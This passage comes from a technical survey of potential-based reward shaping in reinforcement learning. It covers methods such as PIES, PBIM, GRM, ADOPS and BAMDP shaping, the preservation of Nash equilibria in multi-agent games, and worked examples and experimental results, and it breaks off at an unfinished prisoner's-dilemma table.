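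Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021) give a similar explanation in *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, the journal version of the work, and report the potentials from the small grid. For the last move before the goal, $\Phi$ was −0.29 after 10 episodes and −0.97 after 30. For the first move of the route, it was −0.09 after 10 episodes and −0.97 after 60. The shaping rewards in the Q-table came from earlier, less negative potentials than the ones the agent was now adding, so the sum was too low for exactly the moves the expert recommended. The agent began to find the best route after about 50 episodes, when the potentials had nearly stopped changing.

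According to the formula for $W$, reversing the sign of the expert's reward would make the early push go the right way. But the shaping reward would then no longer match what the expert specified, and DPBA was designed to make it match. Behboudian and colleagues didn't try the reversal and instead stopped changing the reward.

### Policy-invariant explicit shaping

In policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent again keeps two tables. The Q-table learns from the task reward alone. The second table learns from the expert's reward, with its sign unchanged in the simplest version, so that $\Phi(s,a)$ estimates the total of expert rewards that will follow an action. The two meet only when the agent picks an action:

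$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \xi\,\Phi(s,a)\big]$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode until it reaches zero, where it stays. The designer chooses $C$, the number of episodes for which the advice lasts.

Unlike in look-ahead advice, the Q-values here aren't missing the potential, so adding it introduces a real bias, which the designer can remove at any time.

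The guarantee comes from removing the advice. Once $\xi$ is zero, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner whose starting table contains what it learned under advice, and Sarsa converges to the optimal values from any starting table. As Behboudian and colleagues note, this requires the usual convergence conditions, which include continued exploration. PIES gives no guarantee about the policy while $\xi$ is positive or when it first reaches zero. If the designer has ended exploration by then, the agent can keep behaving badly in ways it learned from the advice.

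How long bad advice misleads the agent depends on the size of the advice as well as on $C$. In the one-step task with the mistaken expert, the trained agent compares 1 for the good action with $0 + 2\xi$ for the bad one, so it chooses wrongly until $\xi$ falls below a half. With $C = 100$, this takes about 50 episodes. It would take about 95 if the expert had given 20 instead of 2.

PIES closely resembles other methods. Behboudian and colleagues compare it in particular with Knox and Stone's action biasing, whose good results give PIES some independent support. Knox and Stone's model predicts the immediate feedback for an action, while PIES learns the long-run total of that feedback. A PIES agent can therefore take a step the expert gives no feedback on in order to reach states where the expert approves of what it does.

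The comparison leaves out a drawback of learning the long-run total. In the 20 by 20 grid, expert rewards stop at the goal, so an agent that learned to maximise them would value the final step at 1 and pushing against the wall at 100, even though each recommendation is sensible. The weight has to fall before these values affect the agent's behaviour.

### How PIES performed

On the 2 by 2 grid, PIES found the shortest route with the bad expert and learned slightly faster than plain Sarsa with the good one. Plain Sarsa solves such a small grid within a few episodes, which left little room for improvement. On three larger tasks (the 20 by 20 grid, cart pole and mountain car), PIES learned faster than both plain Sarsa and corrected DPBA. The cart pole task was an easier version in which an episode ends after 200 steps.

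All three larger tasks used good advice, so the only evidence in these experiments that PIES recovers from harmful advice comes from a four-cell grid. The theorem covers larger tasks in the limit, but it doesn't specify how long recovery takes.

The comparisons also favored PIES somewhat, because Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of $C$ and reported the best one for each kind of advice. On the small grid, that was 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. Choosing $C$ this way requires knowing whether the advice is good, and a designer who knew that would have little need for protection from bad advice. With the bad expert and $C = 50$, the agent still found the best route soon after the weight reached zero, so a poor choice of $C$ slowed learning but did not change the final result.

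Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove this choice. Before each episode, their agent decides whether to act on its Q-table or on the advice table, and it learns from the results which works better. This is a bandit problem, like finding the best of several slot machines by playing them. Standard bandit methods assume that each option's average return stays fixed, but the Q-table's returns start low and improve. A method that relies on past averages can therefore keep choosing mediocre advice because it gave better returns early on.

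Their simplest remedy, lazy PIES, picks between the two tables by coin toss until the average return from following the advice falls below that from following the Q-table, then drops the advice for good. It never drops the Q-table, so the agent can still reach the optimal policy. But averages over the whole history change slowly. Suppose the advice always earns 0.5, while the return from the Q-table rises by 0.01 each time the agent uses it, up to 0.95. The Q-table's return overtakes the advice's after about 50 uses, but its average return does so only after about 100. Satsangi and Behboudian acknowledge that an unlucky early episode can also make lazy PIES discard good advice.

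Two other versions fit a neural network to each table's past returns, constrain the fitted curve to rise, and compare the tables' predicted returns over the remaining episodes. UCB-PIES favours the table with the higher optimistic estimate. Racing PIES picks either table with equal probability until the estimates clearly differ. Both versions assume that a table's returns never get worse and don't depend on how often the agent used the other table. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with the method's purpose, which is to let the agent improve its Q-table by following advice.

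The methods were tested on a 20 by 20 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal, a penalty of 0.1 per step and three kinds of advice. With good advice, all three versions learned faster than an agent without shaping. With advice that pointed away from the goal, lazy PIES dropped it almost immediately, and the other two were briefly misled but recovered. The third kind of advice led east to a nearer exit with a reward of only 5. An ordinary bandit method kept taking that exit, while UCB-PIES found the real goal almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and racing PIES found it later. This is a better test of misleading advice than the four-cell grid. The tests with neural networks, on cart pole and the video game Pong, again used only good advice.

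### The cost of a time limit

Advice that fades is a poor fit for tasks where the agent still needs help late in training, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested PIES on this game, with a reward for visiting unfamiliar states in place of an expert. The weight on this reward reached zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its scores dropped quickly as the weight approached zero, and they never recovered. It finished below an agent that kept the reward throughout, although with 20 runs each, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.059$).

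The test changed PIES in an important way by applying the weight to the exploration reward itself, so the agent learned from a fading bonus. The original method leaves the reward alone and biases only the choice of action. In the 2026 survey, Bahrpeyma treats that separation as the defining feature of PIES and also accepts the case against DPBA. Keeping the bonus out of the Q-table might have made the drop smaller, because the agent would have been learning the task's own values throughout.

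It would not have removed the time limit. The 2025 paper uses the halfway point as a compromise between time to explore with the bonus and time to converge without it. A larger $C$ gives the agent more help but leaves fewer episodes for the guarantee to take effect, and if $C$ exceeds the length of the run, the guarantee never applies.

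## Can shaping depend on the agent's history or curiosity and stay safe?

In games like *Montezuma's Revenge*, the extra reward often comes from novelty instead of an expert. A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited or can't yet predict. One simple version gives a bonus of $1/n$ on the $n$-th visit to a state. Random network distillation (RND) trains a network to predict the output of a fixed random network and uses the prediction error, which is high in unfamiliar states, as the bonus.

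The 1999 theorem doesn't cover such bonuses, because the same move earns 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the tenth. These bonuses can also change the best policy. In the "noisy TV" problem, an agent that earns a bonus for surprise finds a screen that flips between random images. The images never become predictable, so the agent can collect the bonus forever by watching.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a more ordinary failure. Suppose $\gamma = 0.995$, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the $n$-th step on a tile earns a bonus of $0.025/n$. An agent that has just arrived next to the goal loses about 0.005 for each step it waits. But a second step on its tile earns 0.0125, a third 0.0083 and a fourth 0.00625, so the bonus makes it optimal to wait three steps before finishing.

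### Potentials over histories

Let $h$ be the agent's history, meaning every state, action and reward so far. One more step extends it to $h'$. The shaping reward is

$$F = \gamma\Phi(h') - \Phi(h)$$

Telescoping still works because $\Phi$ gives each history a single number, which shaping adds when the agent reaches that history and subtracts when the agent moves on. After $T$ steps, only $\gamma^T\Phi(h_T) - \Phi(h_0)$ remains. This in effect replaces states with histories, which is one of the five cases in Bahrpeyma's analysis of dynamic potentials.

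The boundary term needs more care than before, because almost anything the agent does can affect it. Suppose the potential is the number of different states visited and there is no discounting. An agent that wanders through 30 different states before reaching the goal collects 18 more in shaping reward than one that takes a direct route through 12. The usual remedy, setting the final potential to zero, removes this advantage because the last step then cancels the shaping reward collected along the way.

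### Paying each bonus back

Forbes and colleagues' method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), turns almost any existing bonus into a safe one in this way. They define the potential as minus the total of the bonuses still to come, but it is easier to use the bonuses already received. If $F_i$ is the bonus at step $i$, let

$$\Phi(h_t) = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{i-t}F_i$$

Each step adds the new bonus to this potential and divides the sum by $\gamma$. Substituting the potential into the shaping formula gives $\gamma\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t) = F_t$, so the ordinary bonus is already the discounted change in a history potential. Only the boundary term is wrong, and PBIM corrects it by setting the final potential to zero. The agent then receives its bonuses as usual until the last step, when PBIM subtracts the whole accumulated potential from the reward.

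With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of $3/0.9^3 \approx 4.12$ at step 3 cancels a bonus of 3 at step 0, because the penalty discounted back to step 0 is exactly 3.

Generalised reward matching (GRM), from the same paper, allows other repayment schedules. Number the steps of an episode from 0 to $N-1$, and let $m_{t,i}$ be the share of the bonus from step $i$ that the agent repays at step $t$. The shaping reward becomes

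$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{i-t}F_i\,m_{t,i}$$

The schedule has to meet two conditions:

- The agent repays every bonus in full by the end of the episode, so the shares for each bonus add up to 1.
- The agent never repays a bonus before receiving it, so $m_{t,i} = 0$ whenever $i > t$.

The next table shows two schedules applied to the same four bonuses, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The bonus for the last step always cancels itself, because no later step remains in which to offset it.

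| Step | Bonus | Repaid one step later | Repaid at the end (PBIM) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | −1.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.22 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.11 | −7.70 |
| Discounted sum | 6.34 | 0 | 0 |

Shaping doesn't change the best policy because an agent's choice of action at step $t$ can't affect its remaining shaping reward. Any bonuses it earns from then on cancel by the end of the episode, so the remaining shaping reward is minus its current balance, which depends only on the past.

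The argument holds only if the bonus depends on what the agent has done so far and not on its later actions. This allows bonuses based on counts or prediction errors, but not empowerment, which rewards the agent for being in states where its future actions will have a large effect. The episode must also end, because PBIM subtracts the bonuses at the end and an agent that could postpone it forever would keep them.

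Forbes and colleagues also claim that every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies is a GRM reward, which is slightly too strong. Every GRM reward sums to zero over an episode, while an ordinary state potential with a terminal value of zero sums to $-\Phi(s_0)$. Their proof assumes that no bonus is fully cancelled on the step where it is given, but this cannot hold for the last bonus. The two sums differ only by an amount fixed at the start of the episode, so the claim holds once that amount is removed, and the difference does not affect which policies are optimal.

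### Repayment in practice

Subtracting each bonus one step later, scaled by $1/\gamma$, gives a shaping reward of $F_t - F_{t-1}/\gamma$. This is look-back advice with the bonus as the potential, so one-step Sarsa can again settle on a worse action because it doesn't attribute the subtraction to the action that produced the bonus.

A longer delay between a bonus and the deduction that cancels it makes the connection between them harder to learn. Forbes and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, because a bonus no longer guides an agent that has learned to expect the deduction. The delay shouldn't be so long that the agent is still seeking bonuses when training ends.

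Their main test was DoorKey, an 8 by 8 grid where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was the one from the waiting example, with separate counts for each position with and without the key. The learner used PPO and a network with memory. The table shows the results for $\gamma = 0.995$ and a bonus of $0.025/n$. The normalised versions first subtract the average bonus from each bonus. Without this subtraction, PBIM gives small positive rewards throughout the episode and a large penalty at the end, which can teach the agent to avoid places where episodes end, including the goal.

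| Method | Training steps to converge (millions) | Average episode length afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | Never | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | Never | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| Repayment after 10 steps | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| Repayment after 10 steps, normalised | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| Repayment after 1 step | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| Repayment after 1 step, normalised | 1.67 | 37.5 |

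The agent with the plain bonus took about 25 steps too many per episode, as expected from the waiting example. Repayment after 10 steps removed this excess and was also the fastest. Normalised PBIM removed less than half of it. PBIM doesn't change which policy is best, so an agent that takes 51 steps when others take 37 has not found that policy. Each row seems to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the game, so small differences between methods mean little.

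With a weaker bonus of $0.005/n$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting is no longer worthwhile, because it gains at most 0.0025 and loses about 0.01 near the goal. All the methods then ended up between 35.9 and 37.4 steps.

In a second test, a Q-learning agent had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal 13 moves away. An agent with no bonus learned this easily, finding the best route in about 500 episodes. An agent with plain RND needed about 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards. Of the agents with bonuses, only the two whose bonuses were cancelled one step later consistently found the shortest route across ten runs.

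Long episodes are a much bigger problem for PBIM. With $\gamma = 0.99$, cancelling a bonus 1,000 steps later takes a penalty about 23,000 times as large. Discounting shrinks that penalty to the size of the bonus when the return is calculated, but a neural network has to learn from the undiscounted penalty.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an episode can last 4,500 steps. For an episode that long, the repayment factor is over $10^{19}$, and the final rewards did reach that size. The PBIM agent almost immediately learned to stand still and never scored. GRM did better with shorter delays, but even with a delay of one step it scored significantly less than plain RND, both with normalisation ($p = 0.009$) and without ($p = 0.031$), over ten runs each.

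### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

Policy invariance does not require a method to cancel every bonus. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward doubles every reward. This leaves the best policy unchanged, even though the total bonus depends heavily on what the agent does. No potential-based reward can have this effect, and GRM would cancel the bonus completely.

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which the 2025 paper introduces, steps in only when a bonus would change how an action compares with the current policy. The learner keeps two sets of value estimates, one for the task reward ($V_E$ and $Q_E$) and one for the bonuses ($V_I$). When an action with bonus $F$ leads to $s'$, ADOPS computes

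$$\Omega = \big[V_E(s) + V_I(s)\big] - \big[Q_E(s,a) + F + \gamma V_I(s')\big]$$

This is the combined value of following the current policy minus the combined value of the action. ADOPS then adds a correction to the bonus:

- If the action is worse than the policy on the task alone ($Q_E < V_E$), the correction is $\min(0, \Omega - \epsilon)$. This lowers the action's combined value to just below the policy's, unless it is already lower.
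- Otherwise, the correction is $\max(0, \Omega)$, which raises the action's combined value to at least the policy's.

In this example, the current policy takes actions $a$ and $b$ equally often.

| | Action $a$ | Action $b$ | Policy average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task value | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Bonus now | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Discounted later bonuses | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Combined value | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Correction | −1 − ε | +1 | |
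| Corrected value | 12 − ε | 12 | |

Without the correction, the agent would prefer $a$, which is worse at the task. The correction makes it prefer $b$, but only by ε, which was $10^{-7}$ in the experiments. ADOPS compares each action only with the current policy, so it keeps worse actions below the policy's value and the others at or above it. Two actions that are both worse than the policy can still change order if one has a large bonus. ADOPS can also change the size of the differences between action values, which state potentials can't. Here, an agent that picks $a$ loses only ε in the shaped task but 2 in the original.

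An ideal version of ADOPS uses the values of the optimal policy, which the learner doesn't have. The practical version uses the values of the current policy, and its proof also assumes that training converges, that the value estimates are exact, and that the agent doesn't end up with a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve. The paper argues that bounded errors in the estimates do only bounded harm, but it doesn't work out how much they can change the final policy. However, ADOPS doesn't need episodes that end, and its bonuses may depend on future actions.

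The requirement for accurate estimates is a problem because curiosity bonuses are most useful before the agent has found any reward, when the task estimates carry almost no information. If they happen to rate a promising action slightly below average, ADOPS will cut the bonus for trying it.

A variant called ADOPES therefore phases the correction in, from zero at the start of training to full strength at the end, so the agent receives plain RND bonuses early on. PIES also starts with the full bonus, but removes it as training goes on instead of keeping and correcting it.

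On *Montezuma's Revenge*, with 20 runs per version, ADOPS and both of the ADOPES variants tested scored significantly higher than PIES (for ADOPS, $p \approx 0.00004$). Only ADOPES with the full RND bonus is reported as significantly better than plain RND ($p = 0.038$). This is modest evidence, because it is the best result from three variants. The variant with half the bonus learned fastest, which suggests that the usual RND bonus is too large for this game.

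These scores show that ADOPES doesn't severely hinder exploration the way PBIM does. They don't test policy invariance, because nobody checked whether the agents' policies were close to optimal.

### Knowledge as part of the state

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that taking back everything at the end of an episode also makes little sense for bonuses that reward learning. What an agent has learned about a maze remains useful in the next episode.

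A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) includes the agent's knowledge in the state. The agent doesn't know which task it is in, only how likely each possible task is. Each BAMDP state combines the agent's physical state with its full history. A BAMDP policy specifies what to do after any possible experience, so it is a complete learning algorithm.

Their example is a caterpillar on a weed that gives a reward of 21 per step. Moving between the weed and a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. There is a 10% chance that the bush gives 150 on every step, and otherwise it gives nothing. With $\gamma = 0.95$, staying on the weed is worth 420, while checking the bush and returning if it is empty is worth about 600. An agent that assumes it will never change its plan stays on the weed, because committing to the bush forever is worth only 280. A bonus for gathering information can make up the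 difference. A bonus for watching a noisy TV is misplaced, because the TV provides many observations but none that help the agent earn more.

The exact result of Lidayan and colleagues concerns meta-learning, in which an outer program searches for a good learning algorithm by trying candidates on many tasks. Each candidate's entire lifetime is a single trajectory in the BAMDP, so a history potential telescopes over it. Every candidate's expected return changes by the same $-\Phi(h_0)$, which leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged. As in the 1999 theorem, no other form of shaping reward is safe for every possible BAMDP.

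They tested this on a slot-machine task with two arms, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each candidate had ten pulls to find and use the better arm. When the potential was the number of pulls of whichever arm paid out first, the outer program learned faster and still reached the optimal strategy. When the outer program received the same count directly as a bonus, it settled on an algorithm that kept pulling that arm, even if it was the worse one.

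This result guarantees the best performance during learning, but the agent may not find the best policy. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the caterpillar's trip to the bush is worth about 14 and staying is worth 42, so the best learning algorithm never checks the bush, even when it is full of food.

For ordinary reinforcement learning, where the aim is a good final policy, their guarantee is weaker. The potential has to be bounded and must never decrease during training. The number of different states visited so far is an example, if the count carries over between episodes. Suppose that an episode lasts $N$ steps and starts at training step $t$. Its expected shaped return under policy $\pi$ is

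$$E_\pi[G] - \Phi(h_t) + \gamma^N E_\pi\big[\Phi(h_{t+N})\big]$$

where $G$ is the task return. Only the last term can distort the choice of policy. A bounded potential that never decreases has to level off, so for any margin ε there is a time after which it will rise by less than ε in total. From then on, a policy that the agent follows because it has the highest shaped return is within ε of the best policy for the task.

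The guarantee is therefore approximate and holds only after some unspecified time. Before then, the bonus can mislead the agent. The guarantee also requires the agent to follow the policy that is best under shaping. Otherwise, the potential might be flat only because the agent has stopped exploring.

In one of their tests, an agent faced 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. The potential was the number of different levers tried. If the agent has tried $k$ levers and $\gamma = 0.9$, pulling a new one earns a shaping reward of $0.9(k+1) - k = 0.9 - 0.1k$, and pulling an old one earns $-0.1k$, which is always 0.9 less. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull earns a shaping reward of −10, so shaping no longer favours any lever. The agent tried more levers than it did without shaping and still settled on the right one. With a bonus for varying its pulls, it kept switching between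 the right lever and others.

The proof also requires all episodes to have the same length. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential that has levelled off at 100, the last term is about 60 if the episode ends after 50 steps and 13 if it ends after 200, so the agent gains from ending early. In a mountain car test, Lidayan and colleagues corrected for this by discounting the final potential as though every episode had lasted the full 200 steps.

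The potential in that test was the car's greatest distance from the bottom of the valley so far, smoothed over time. With it, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than without shaping. With a direct bonus for the current distance, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary state potential was safe but didn't help, possibly because the car lost the reward whenever it rolled back.

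A prediction-error bonus doesn't fit this form, because the error can go down as well as up. Lidayan and colleagues replaced it with two potentials. A state potential measures how unfamiliar each state is to a model that stays fixed within an episode, and a history potential records the best accuracy the agent's predictions have reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. In a noisy-TV task with eight states, the original bonus, when large enough, led a Q-learning agent to watch the screen. With the replacement, the agent learned to reach the reward faster than without any bonus.

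However, they chose the fixed model by hand. It gave the starting state a potential of 0, the next three states 1 and the four furthest states 3, and the reward was in one of those four. The state potential pointed towards the reward from the beginning, so the test is better evidence that the replacement is safe than that it explores well on its own.

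## Does shaping several agents at once preserve the Nash equilibria?

When several agents learn in the same environment, each can receive its own shaping reward. Researchers had tried this with good results before anyone checked whether the 1999 guarantee still applied. That guarantee is about optimal policies, but with several agents, the best policy for one usually depends on what the others do.

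### Games, best responses and equilibria

A stochastic game, or Markov game, extends the MDP to $n$ agents. In each state $s$, all the agents choose actions at the same time. Their joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$ determines the transition probabilities $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$, and each agent $i$ receives its own reward $R_i(s,\mathbf{a},s')$. A matrix game is a stochastic game with several agents and one state, so a table of payoffs describes it completely.

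A joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$ gives each agent a policy, which may choose actions at random. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$, and $V_i^\pi(s)$ for agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$. A best response to $\pi_{-i}$ is a policy that gives agent $i$ the highest expected return while the others keep to $\pi_{-i}$. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others:

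$$V_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s) \quad\text{for every agent } i, \text{ state } s \text{ and policy } \pi_i'$$

In the stag hunt, a standard matrix game, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. They get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Each hunter's best response is to match the other's choice, so neither choice is optimal regardless of what the other does. Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, although hunting stag together gives each hunter twice the payoff of hunting hare together. In an MDP, by contrast, all optimal policies have the same value.

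An equilibrium may also require random choices, whereas every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. *Decomposition of games* (2019) notes that in the game's only equilibrium, both players choose each side with probability one half.

With several agents, then, the natural counterpart of policy invariance is that the shaped and original games have the same set of Nash equilibria.

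### Why every deviation keeps its gain

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) gave a different proof of the same result in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* and added a converse. Their article was under review when Devlin and Kudenko's proof appeared.

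Let agent $i$ receive the shaping reward $F_i(s,s') = \gamma\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$, where $\Phi_i$ is its own potential. Along any sequence of states and joint actions, these rewards telescope to $-\Phi_i(s_0)$. The actions don't appear in the total, so it makes no difference which agent caused which transition. Averaging over all the sequences that a joint policy can produce gives

$$V_{i,\text{shaped}}^{\pi}(s) = V_i^{\pi}(s) - \Phi_i(s)$$

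for every joint policy $\pi$. If agent $i$ switches from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ while the others carry on as before, the values before and after the switch have both dropped by $\Phi_i(s)$. The gain from the switch is therefore the same as without shaping:

$$V_{i,\text{shaped}}^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s) - V_{i,\text{shaped}}^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s) = V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s)$$

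A joint policy from which no agent could gain in the original game has the same property in the shaped game, and vice versa.

Lu and colleagues work with the Bellman equation instead. For a given equilibrium, let $Q_i^*(s,\mathbf{a})$ be agent $i$'s expected return if the agents take joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and follow the equilibrium afterwards. In each state, these values are the payoffs of a matrix game, and the equilibrium policies for that state are an equilibrium of that game. Shaping subtracts $\Phi_i(s)$ from all of agent $i$'s payoffs, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. The reduced payoffs satisfy the Bellman equation of the shaped game, so they are the expected returns in that game under the same policies.

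The two papers define equilibrium slightly differently. Devlin and Kudenko compare returns from one starting state, while Lu and colleagues require best responses from every state, including states that the agents would never reach. The proof covers both definitions because shaping shifts agent $i$'s value by $\Phi_i(s)$ from any starting state $s$.

Devlin and Kudenko also tested the result on a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a state where both agents must pick $a$ or $b$. They earn 10 if they pick the same letter and lose 10 otherwise. To mislead one group of agents, the experimenters set potentials of 5 for the starting state, 10 for the coordination state and 15 for the mismatch state. Another group received plain bonuses of 10 for entering the coordination state and 30 for entering the mismatch state. The table gives the total reward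 for each outcome, without discounting and with a potential of 0 at the end. It omits a bonus of 5 for entering the starting state, which is the same for every outcome.

| Outcome | Task reward | With misleading potentials | With plain bonuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe route | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Same letter | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Different letters | −10 | −15 | 30 |

The potentials subtract 5 from the payoff of every outcome, so a mismatch is still the worst outcome, whereas the plain bonuses make it the best. Agents with plain bonuses learned to mismatch, while those with misleading potentials never settled on a mismatch in 100 runs.

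### What else stays the same

The proof for one agent makes no assumption about the other agents' rewards. A designer can therefore shape any number of agents, each with a different potential, without changing the Nash equilibria.

The original and shaped games also have the same ε-equilibria. In these approximate equilibria, no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone, and shaping doesn't change these gains. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) measures the distance from equilibrium by the largest gain available to any agent, so shaping doesn't change this distance either.

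Other changes to the payoffs come with a much weaker guarantee. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows that if the payoffs of two games differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$, an equilibrium of one is a $2\varepsilon_0$-equilibrium of the other. Bonuses that change payoffs by up to 5 could therefore leave an agent earning up to 10 less than its best response would. Potential-based shaping creates no such shortfall, even when it changes returns by 1,000.

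In a zero-sum game, two agents' rewards add up to zero on every step, but shaping each agent's reward with a separate potential can change that. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a transition raises agent 1's potential from 4 to 6 and lowers agent 2's from 1 to 0. Their shaping rewards are $0.9\times6-4 = 1.4$ and $0-1=-1$, which add up to 0.4. The discounted totals over the whole game still always add up to $-\Phi_1(s_0)-\Phi_2(s_0)$, so the agents' interests remain directly opposed and the equilibria are the same. Setting $\Phi_2 = -\Phi_1$ also keeps each step zero-sum.

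Shaping with state potentials preserves each agent's preferences between equilibria as well as the equilibria themselves. This is because, from a given start, agent $i$'s return drops by the same amount under every joint policy. In matrix games, as *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes, potential-based shaping reduces to constant shifts. In a stag hunt, for example, a potential of 3 for each hunter lowers the payoff for hunting stag together from 4 to 1 and the payoff for hunting hare together from 2 to −1.

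The same property limits what an observer can infer from behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi study how to infer agents' rewards from watching them play an equilibrium. For a deterministic equilibrium, their formula for agent $i$'s possible rewards includes a term $V_i(s) - \gamma E[V_i(s')]$, where $V_i$ can be any function of the state. This term is a shaping reward with potential $-V_i$, so an observer can't tell from equilibrium play whether the agents' rewards were shaped.

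In a potential game, a single function of the joint action changes by exactly what a player gains whenever that player alone switches action. This function is also called a potential, but it is different from the shaping potential. Shaping does not change what a player gains by switching, so the game remains a potential game with the same function. The same applies to the version for stochastic games. This is useful because independent policy-gradient learners converge to an equilibrium in that class, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026).

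Preserving the Nash equilibria doesn't guarantee that learning agents will reach one, or determine which one they will reach. While one agent learns, the others change their policies, so the transition probabilities it faces also change and the convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't apply.

### Is the potential form necessary?

In their converse result, Lu and colleagues state that if $F_i$ is not potential-based, there "may exist" transitions and rewards for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original. As with the 1999 result, a shaping reward that is not potential-based can still preserve the equilibria of a particular game.

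Their proof builds a game with three states in which only player 1's choice matters. From $s_1$, player 1 can go straight to $s_3$ or take a detour through $s_2$, and the game then stays in $s_3$ forever. Let

$$\Delta = F_1(s_1,s_2) + \gamma F_1(s_2,s_3) - F_1(s_1,s_3)$$

be the extra shaping reward for the detour. The direct route has a task reward of $\Delta/2$ and the detour has none. If $\Delta$ is positive, the direct route is better by $\Delta/2$ in the original game but worse by $\Delta/2$ after shaping.

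In this case, only one agent makes a decision, and the others don't affect the outcome. The case shows that the 1999 result still holds when other agents are present, but it doesn't show whether a carelessly chosen bonus does more harm when agents affect one another.

The calculation also leaves out the shaping reward for staying in $s_3$. Suppose $F_1$ is 1 on every transition and $\gamma = 0.9$. This constant bonus is potential-based, with a potential of −10 everywhere, so it can't change any equilibrium. But $\Delta = 1 + 0.9 - 1 = 0.9$, so by the proof's reasoning, player 1 would switch to the detour. Both routes actually collect a total discounted bonus of 10, so the direct route keeps its lead of 0.45.

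The published proof therefore works only if staying in $s_3$ earns no shaping reward. It is incomplete, but the theorem is correct and the gap is easy to close. We can subtract the shaping reward for staying in $s_3$ from $F_1$ on every transition. In an endless discounted game, this changes all returns by the same amount, so the equilibria don't change. With a suitable choice of the three states, the argument then applies to the remaining shaping reward.

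### Potentials that change during learning

The 2012 theorem on dynamic potentials also covers several agents, because Devlin and Kudenko proved it for an arbitrary agent $i$ in a stochastic game. The timing rule is the same as for a single agent, but each agent needs its own record of the potential a state had on arrival. Agent $i$'s shaping rewards then add up to $-\Phi_i(s_0,t_0)$, which is fixed before anyone acts. Shaping therefore doesn't change how much an agent gains by deviating, even if the potential later changes in response to the other agents' actions.

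They tested this on the coordination game, with the safe route now worth 5. Each agent drew a new random potential for every state it entered. In one version, the potentials lay between 0 and 50 in every state. In a misleading version, they lay between 35 and 50 for the mismatch state and between 0 and 15 for the others. Although the potentials could be up to five times the largest task reward, the agents never settled on mismatching in 100 runs of each version.

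### Potentials over joint actions

In 2011, Devlin and Kudenko wrote that they expected potential-based advice, where the potential also depends on actions, to preserve equilibria too, but they gave no proof. Whether it preserves them depends on whose actions the potential takes as input.

Suppose agent $i$ has a potential $\Phi_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$, where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, and receives look-ahead advice, the discounted potential of the next state and joint action minus that of the current ones. The advice telescopes to minus the potential of the first pair, so

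$$V_{i,\text{shaped}}^{\pi}(s) = V_i^{\pi}(s) - E_{\mathbf{a}\sim\pi(s)}\big[\Phi_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big]$$

One example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The game lasts one round, so shaping subtracts the potential from the payoff. The table gives player 1's payoffs with two different potentials.

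| Player 1, player 2 | Original payoff | Potential of 3 if player 1 defects | Potential of −4 if player 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
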